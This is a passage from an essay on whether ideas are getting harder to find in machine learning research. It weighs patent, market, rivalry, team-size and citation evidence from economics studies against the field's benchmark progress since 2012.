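Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the 2017 draft, questions why steady percentage growth should be the benchmark. Clancy answers that researchers also get better tools as the economy grows, so under reasonable assumptions a constant number of them could sustain constant percentage growth. A simpler answer is that Bloom and colleagues measured medical research by the number of new drugs and years of life saved, not by percentage growth in either, and still found that productivity fell.

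*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) presents the most direct challenge, using patents linked to census records for American firms from 1977 to 2021. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research spending rose for firms as a whole but fell among publicly traded ones. A firm that raised its research spending by 10 percent got about 2.6 percent more patents at the start of the period and 4.8 percent more near the end. Patents also remained as closely tied to a firm's growth as before, but the growth that patents did not account for declined.

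An essay in the magazine Asterisk concludes from these results that markets are to blame. Crop yields would stagnate, for example, if breeders produced better seeds every year but farmers did not buy them. According to the essay, firms now produce three times as many breakthrough patents per research dollar as in 1977, but the stock market value of the average patent has fallen. A patent counts as a breakthrough if its wording differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones.

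Patents per dollar can rise while research productivity, as Bloom and colleagues define it, falls. Suppose the stock of ideas doubles while the average researcher goes from 10 new ideas a year to 15. Each researcher now produces 50 percent more ideas, but the percentage each adds to the stock is 25 percent smaller. Fort and colleagues themselves relate a firm's growth to the percentage growth of its patent stock, and a larger stock needs more new patents to grow by the same percentage. The two sets of results would conflict if every patent instead improved technology by the same percentage. Fort and colleagues also acknowledge that patents cover only some ideas.

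The market explanation may well account for part of the slowdown in firms and the economy, but it cannot explain a fall in productivity on machine learning benchmarks, because researchers score a program by testing it, whether or not anyone buys it. Transistor counts depend less on markets than sales or economic growth do, which is another reason to treat chips as the best comparison.

Rivalry between innovators is more relevant to machine learning. Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, found that the returns to research in American manufacturing rose sharply between 1976 and 2018, while innovations became obsolete sooner as competition between technologies intensified. A company can then gain more from its research while the industry progresses no faster. Vision papers follow a similar pattern when they all beat the same old baseline but do little to raise the overall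 record.

The mix of people doing research may also have changed. Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu, cited by Fort and colleagues, attribute falling research productivity to a shift of workers from production into research, and expect the decline to be temporary. If the same happened in machine learning, part of the fall after 2012 would come from this change in who was doing the research and should ease once recruitment slows. Changes in the number of papers per author show little sign of this, but they don't measure the quality of the papers.

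### Larger teams and longer reference lists

Publication records can also show signs of age in a field. The economist Benjamin Jones found in 2009 that American inventors were getting their first patents at older ages and working in larger teams. He proposed that people have more to learn before they reach the frontier, so they train for longer, specialise more narrowly and need more collaborators.

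AI research shows some of the same signs. Besides the growth in authors per paper, *Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?* reports that AI papers had longer reference lists in 2023 than in 1983. Reference lists would lengthen if new work depended on a growing body of earlier results.

Both trends have other likely causes. Searching for papers is far easier than it was in 1983, there are many more to cite, and the main machine learning conferences don't count references towards their page limits. Teams may look larger partly because researchers name co-authors more generously. Neither measure shows how much a paper improved the technology.

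The four-decade rise in the length of reference lists is also weak evidence about what happened in 2012. If deep learning gave researchers a new supply of ideas, reference lists should have become shorter for a time, or at least cited more recent work, as researchers stopped needing the literature on hand-designed features. Such a break would be better evidence that the field reset and then aged than the long rise is.

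In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021), Johan Chu and James Evans analyzed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers. They found that in fields that publish more papers each year, a larger share of citations goes to works that are already famous, and new papers are less likely to become famous. They suggest that readers with too many papers to read fall back on the ones everyone knows, so good new ideas go unnoticed.

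Machine learning grew so quickly after 2012 that its size may have made it harder for new methods to replace established ones. The long use of ResNet, from 2015, as a baseline is consistent with this. But citations measure attention, and a method can keep getting attention because nobody has found a much better one. Computer vision already had a large literature in 2012, yet most teams in the ImageNet contest dropped hand-designed features within two years. The contest probably helped, because everyone could see AlexNet's score without waiting for other papers to cite it.
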